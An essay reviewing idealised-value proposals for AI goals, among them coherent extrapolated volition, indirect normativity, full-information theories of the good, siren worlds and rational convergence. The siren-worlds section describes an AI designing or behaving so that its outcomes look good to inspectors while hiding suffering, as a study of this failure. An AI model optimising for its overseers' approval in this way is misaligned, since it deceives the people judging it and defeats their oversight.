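People who propose idealised procedures usually present them openly as definitions. They define what the smoker wants as whatever she would conclude under better conditions for thinking, so they don't have to claim that her brain already contains a finished answer. The approach also seems well suited to Armstrong's test of whether people would reject the results, since their own reflection produces them.

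### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*. An AI extrapolates Fred's volition by working out what he would choose if he were different in certain ways.

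Yudkowsky proposes idealising everyone alive in four ways. First, people know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes. Second, they think faster and better, so they see a simple plan that would otherwise have taken them another week to find. Third, they are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes probably has a volition to quit. Fourth, people have "grown up farther together", so the AI predicts how they would influence each other rather than what each would conclude alone.

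The AI then combines the wishes of billions of these extrapolated people and acts where they agree. It gives a wish less weight if it is unpredictable (*spread*), if it contradicts itself (*muddle*) or if the person's present self would struggle to understand it (*distance*). A clear, strong preference held by 10% of people can cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Objections count for more than requests. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecake, but he doesn't think it should fill our lives with cheesecake.

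All this is only a starting point, because the AI first asks the extrapolated people what procedure they would prefer. Within days of drafting the rules for weighing wishes, Yudkowsky demoted them to a possible later arrangement, since starting with a compromise may make it hard to agree on anything better. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent.

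In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky said that if the design worked, the collective volition would itself make the decisions about the AI's code, and was not something external for a separate AI to satisfy. He still judged the definition by another standard, since he described the task as finding a procedure such that "our volition, as defined, is what we intuitively want".

Idealised people could still reach a terrible verdict. Yudkowsky considers a world where only 20% of people turn out to care about fairness. The other 80% might then allow anyone to create conscious beings on a computer and torture them. He calls this a real possibility, but he refuses to add a bill of rights, because programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. He would let the programmers refuse to go ahead. They might also appoint a broad-minded "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted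 outcome and answer only yes or no.

### Indirect normativity

*Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would determine the goal. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to describe such a process precisely enough to serve as a mathematical definition. His summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion below it explain the steps.

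1. Researchers record one person's brain in detail and define H as the mathematical model of a brain that explains the recordings.
2. They define T, an imaginary computer with unlimited power, and connect H to it.
3. The person in H uses T to build a pleasant place to live and to create colleagues, who may be copies of himself or other people. They think for as long as they like about what is good.
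4. They return a single number, U, between 0 and 1. The AI in our world acts to make U as high as possible.

The AI can affect U because the people in step 3 may simulate our world, with the AI in it, and base the number on how things turn out.

Nobody has to run this process, because the AI only needs good guesses about U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares such a definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. We can already guess that these people would give a low number to a world full of torture, and Christiano hopes that an AI as clever as we are could do the same.

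A reader of the summary doubted this. Suppose the definition contains only a scrambled version of the brain recordings, which T could unscramble by trying every possibility. U is the same number as before, and we can still guess that torture lowers it. But an AI with ordinary computing power can't unscramble the recordings, so it learns nothing about the person from the definition, even though the definition is precise. Christiano answered that the AI could watch people or ask them, but the reader wondered how it would know what to ask.

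Christiano offered the proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

### Full information and the conditional fallacy

Philosophers were already debating definitions of this kind. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts. By this definition, if a man has disliked all dogs since one bit him as a child, his dislike isn't rational if he would lose it by dwelling on how seldom dogs bite.

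Peter Railton (1986) made the informed person an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, which on Railton's account makes clear fluids good for him.

Railton's version avoids one form of the *conditional fallacy*, which Robert Shope named in 1978. People commit it when they define a fact by what would be true under some condition, and overlook that the condition would change the fact. For example, a tourist lost in a city needs a map, but if she were fully informed, she would know every street and wouldn't want one. A definition based on what she would want for herself when informed therefore implies that a map wouldn't help her now. If her informed self instead advised her lost self, considering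 what she needs while lost, it would recommend the map.

Indirect normativity has a similar problem that an adviser doesn't remove. Anyone who woke up beside an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that they were hypothetical. Christiano expected this discovery to change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter. One of his readers described a worse case: if people are largely selfish, those in the simulation may direct the AI to look after them instead of the biological humans it was supposed to help. Their situation would have given them an interest that the original person didn't have, so they wouldn't be correcting that person's mistake.

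### Which facts, and in what order?

David Velleman replied to Brandt in 1988 that there is no single, ideally vivid way to present a fact. A patient deciding whether to have an operation could study a table of survival rates, a diagram of the incision or a film of the surgery. All three can be accurate, and each may leave her wanting something different.

The order in which an idealised person hears arguments also matters, because an early argument can affect how far she trusts the later ones. Ten arguments can be heard in 3,628,800 different orders, and "full information" requires only that she hear all ten. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this dreads reading it, but would be glad afterwards that she had. Somebody has to decide whether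 her idealised self reads the novel, and her opinions before and after reading it conflict.

In 1994, David Sobel asked how anyone could be fully informed about what it is like to live different lives. One of his examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of living society offers. To compare that life with a concert pianist's, a person would have to know both from the inside. But she can't experience the Amish life while remembering the pianist's, because ignorance of the alternatives is part of the Amish life. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is hard to say why her reaction to suddenly remembering thousands of lives should settle which was best for her.

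### People changed beyond recognition

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that taking in all this information would change a person so much that her new wishes might have no authority over her former self. Carlsmith illustrates the worry with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny, flowing machines. It probably isn't conscious, and he can explain its appeal only by comparing it to happiness and abstract jazz. When ordinary Joe is tempted by a world of happy puppies instead, galaxy Joe warns him that this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

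The two Joes disagree about what is valuable for Joe, and on the theory in question that depends on which idealisation is the right one. We therefore can't assess galaxy Joe's verdict by asking how reliable his instruments are, as we could if he were reporting on a distant planet. Sobel raised the more alarming possibility that an adviser used to a far richer existence might see her ordinary life as we would see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

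Yudkowsky's "distance" is a partial defence, because it gives an incomprehensible future self more power to stop things than to start them. Christiano's proposal has no such limit. One reader compared it to kidnapping someone and keeping him in a box until he answers a moral question, and objected that he might become mentally ill after ten years or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could make himself comfortable and create company. Another reader thought this asked too much of one person, who would have to design a working society while keeping his own values from drifting.

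Colleagues can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also exert social pressure by making a view embarrassing to hold. Copies of one person are especially poor protection against this, because an argument or fashion that wins over one of them is likely to win over the rest. Their unanimity might therefore be little more evidence than the opinion of one copy.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks attitudes create value should care about idealised ones. We prefer the judgement of somebody with a good watch about the time because the watch tracks the time. Someone who believes that idealised attitudes *make* things valuable can't defend requiring full information in this way, because there is no value for the attitudes to track until someone has chosen the idealisation.

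Carlsmith looks for another justification. Information helps people like Lonnie, who wants to feel better, avoid mistakes about how to achieve their aims, but it helps less when those aims conflict. The smoker could know everything about tobacco and still have to choose between her craving and her wish to be rid of it.

A person's own attitudes could select the procedure for idealising her, but they may conflict about that as well, and if they did select it, she could never be mistaken about which procedure to use. Letting her idealised attitudes select it is circular. A procedure could be required to win the approval of the person it produces, but that test is too easy to pass, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

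Yudkowsky tries to avoid the circularity of asking what a person would mean by "wiser" if she were wiser. He starts with her present self and asks what she would mean by "wiser" if she knew more and thought faster, then puts the question again to the person who meets that description. The programmers still choose the first step. Yudkowsky concedes that different first steps may lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion, but he doesn't mind as long as people end up in "a Nice Place to Live". Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves have only as much authority as she chooses to give them, which makes the choice of idealisation another normative assumption.

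### Siren worlds

Christiano's proposal inspired Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). Suppose an evil AI can influence the future only by designing possible worlds for people to inspect. It will design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering at a level of detail no inspector will reach. The more people study it, the more they seem to learn about their own values.

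A search through all possible worlds will find such a world if one is possible, even if no evil AI is involved. Armstrong thinks a more common danger is a *marketing world*, which need not hide anything sinister but is optimised throughout to impress the inspectors. It differs from a good world, where people don't spend their time displaying their happiness to possible observers.

Suppose one random world in 1,000 is acceptable and one in a billion is a marketing world, which outscores everything else. The inspectors examine some number of random worlds and choose the highest-scoring one.

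| Worlds examined | Chance of finding an acceptable world | Chance that the winner is a marketing world |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.001% |
| 100 million | Practically certain | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | Practically certain | 63% |
| 10 billion | Practically certain | Over 99.99% |

Searching beyond 10,000 worlds barely raises the chance of finding an acceptable one and makes a bad choice steadily more likely. More careful inspection doesn't change this pattern, because the winning world also has to pass the inspectors' checks. Better checks may make marketing worlds rarer, so that finding one takes a longer search.

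A reader asked why a world that scores extremely well should be any worse than other worlds that pass. If impressiveness and goodness were unrelated among those worlds, the highest-scoring world would on average be as good as the rest. This is correct, so the argument must also assume a trade-off between the two. Armstrong defends this assumption by imagining two superintelligences that both want their worlds to score highly. One looks after happy, independent people. The other controls puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything, so its world will score higher on almost any scale an outside observer can apply. The assumption is plausible for extreme scores, but it leaves open how high a score has to be before it becomes a bad sign.

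Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. Another reader suggested taking the first world that passes inspection, which Armstrong agreed was better than his own version. If only acceptable worlds and marketing worlds pass, the figures above give about a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at a marketing world, however many worlds exist. People could also consider only the outcomes of 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33.6 million worlds. This fails if one of the options is an AI built to impress the inspectors.

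In indirect normativity, the AI searches for whatever behaviour the simulated people would score most highly. If they judge by looking at a simulation of our world, the AI has a reason to behave in ways that look good to them. Readers of Christiano's summary discussed this risk, and one proposed that the simulated people should keep the AI out of their deliberations until they knew how to study it safely. Coherent extrapolated volition is less exposed to this risk. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want it to provide adequate emergency help, not the best possible future, and the Last Judge looks at one outcome instead of choosing the most attractive of billions. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the result, which selects only very weakly for outcomes that look good.

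### Leaving the problem to wiser selves

Armstrong claimed in 2018 that idealised reflection might stop matching people's values in a transformed world. A defender of indirect normativity asked how we could hope to do better if people in an ideal environment tried as hard as they could to work out what human values are and their answer still didn't match.

Armstrong replied that the idealised people might choose a siren world, give in to social pressure or become twisted by their strange surroundings. He argued that because we can already describe these failures from outside the procedure, its output can't be the definition of human values.

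The defence was that the people inside can think about such failures too. They could seal off part of their society and examine its behaviour from outside. If noticing a flaw is enough to fix it, the flaw would then tend to disappear once anyone could foresee it.

Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these problems, and he didn't trust idealised people other than himself to think of them, or to do so before altering themselves. Other people would presumably think of problems he had missed. That is a reason to include many different people, but a larger group has more complicated social dynamics, which somebody would have to plan for in advance.

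The defender shows that foreseeable flaws alone aren't enough to reject the proposal. We can give the participants a list of them, and any alternative we wrote would come from people with less time and the same weaknesses. But this defence covers only flaws that people can still notice once they have them. If a man slowly comes to enjoy his isolation and forgets why he entered it, the change has damaged the judgement he needed to detect it, and a warning he read beforehand may not help.

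Armstrong's argument about definitions is sound against anyone who says that "human values" *means* the procedure's output, because calling its verdict bad requires some other standard. It doesn't follow that people shouldn't adopt the procedure. Armstrong proposed his own constructed definition even though one can describe failures of it too.

The disagreement had narrowed by the end. Another participant suggested that people today need only supply a critical set of considerations, from which the idealised group could work out the rest. Armstrong agreed, and added that a theory of human values would supply some of them directly. He wanted to settle questions about values early and leave technical ones for later, because we understand the pressures on us now better than those on our simulated successors, and we agree with our present values more than with theirs. This is reasonable for anyone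 who trusts present values, but Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation partly because earlier generations had trusted their own values while keeping slaves.

### Do rational people converge?

If everyone reached the same verdict from any starting point, the order of arguments and the choice of participants would matter much less. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues call the belief that rational people would agree, given enough time, information and freedom from bias, the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometry can be consistent with or without that axiom, and they think people can work on AI safety without assuming convergence.

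As evidence, Leibo and colleagues point to the many disagreements that persist despite more education, information and time to think. People disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, and economies depend on the answer. Leibo and colleagues also cite research on how people learn customs from their culture without knowing which parts make them effective, and infer that cultures change partly by means other than rational argument. Societies hold together through courts, conventions and habits of compromise, which don't require people to agree on values. Leibo and colleagues would therefore replace the question of how to align AI with human values with "How can we live together?"

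This is good evidence against taking convergence for granted, but it comes from ordinary people with ordinary lifespans. Nobody has observed what people would think after centuries of reflection in ideal conditions. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement. He argues that many disputes depend on factual mistakes, and that hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while those who love everyone want much the same. But he doesn't assume convergence, so his proposed AI would act only where people's wishes agree and would do nothing if they never did.

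Defenders of the idea on LessWrong have also given up the claim that there must be a single answer. One imagines 1,000 copies of Paul Christiano living together comfortably, with the AI carrying out a plan only when a large majority of them supports it. Small differences at the start might lead such groups to very different plans, but the defender would still be fairly happy with one drawn at random, because a question with many acceptable answers can still have terrible ones. Another suggests extrapolating people only moderately, guessing that the first steps all lead in roughly the same direction even if there is no final destination.

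This claim is much more modest and more believable. It depends on present-day people finding nearly all the possible verdicts acceptable, and Leibo and colleagues would ask which people. A future that rewards effort and one that preserves rank might both be better than today's world for almost everyone, but people would still care a great deal which they got. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions. He joked about auctioning the dice that would set its random numbers, since nobody could tell which roll would favour them. People could guess much better how the choice of whose brain to scan would affect them, which could give them a motive to fight over it.
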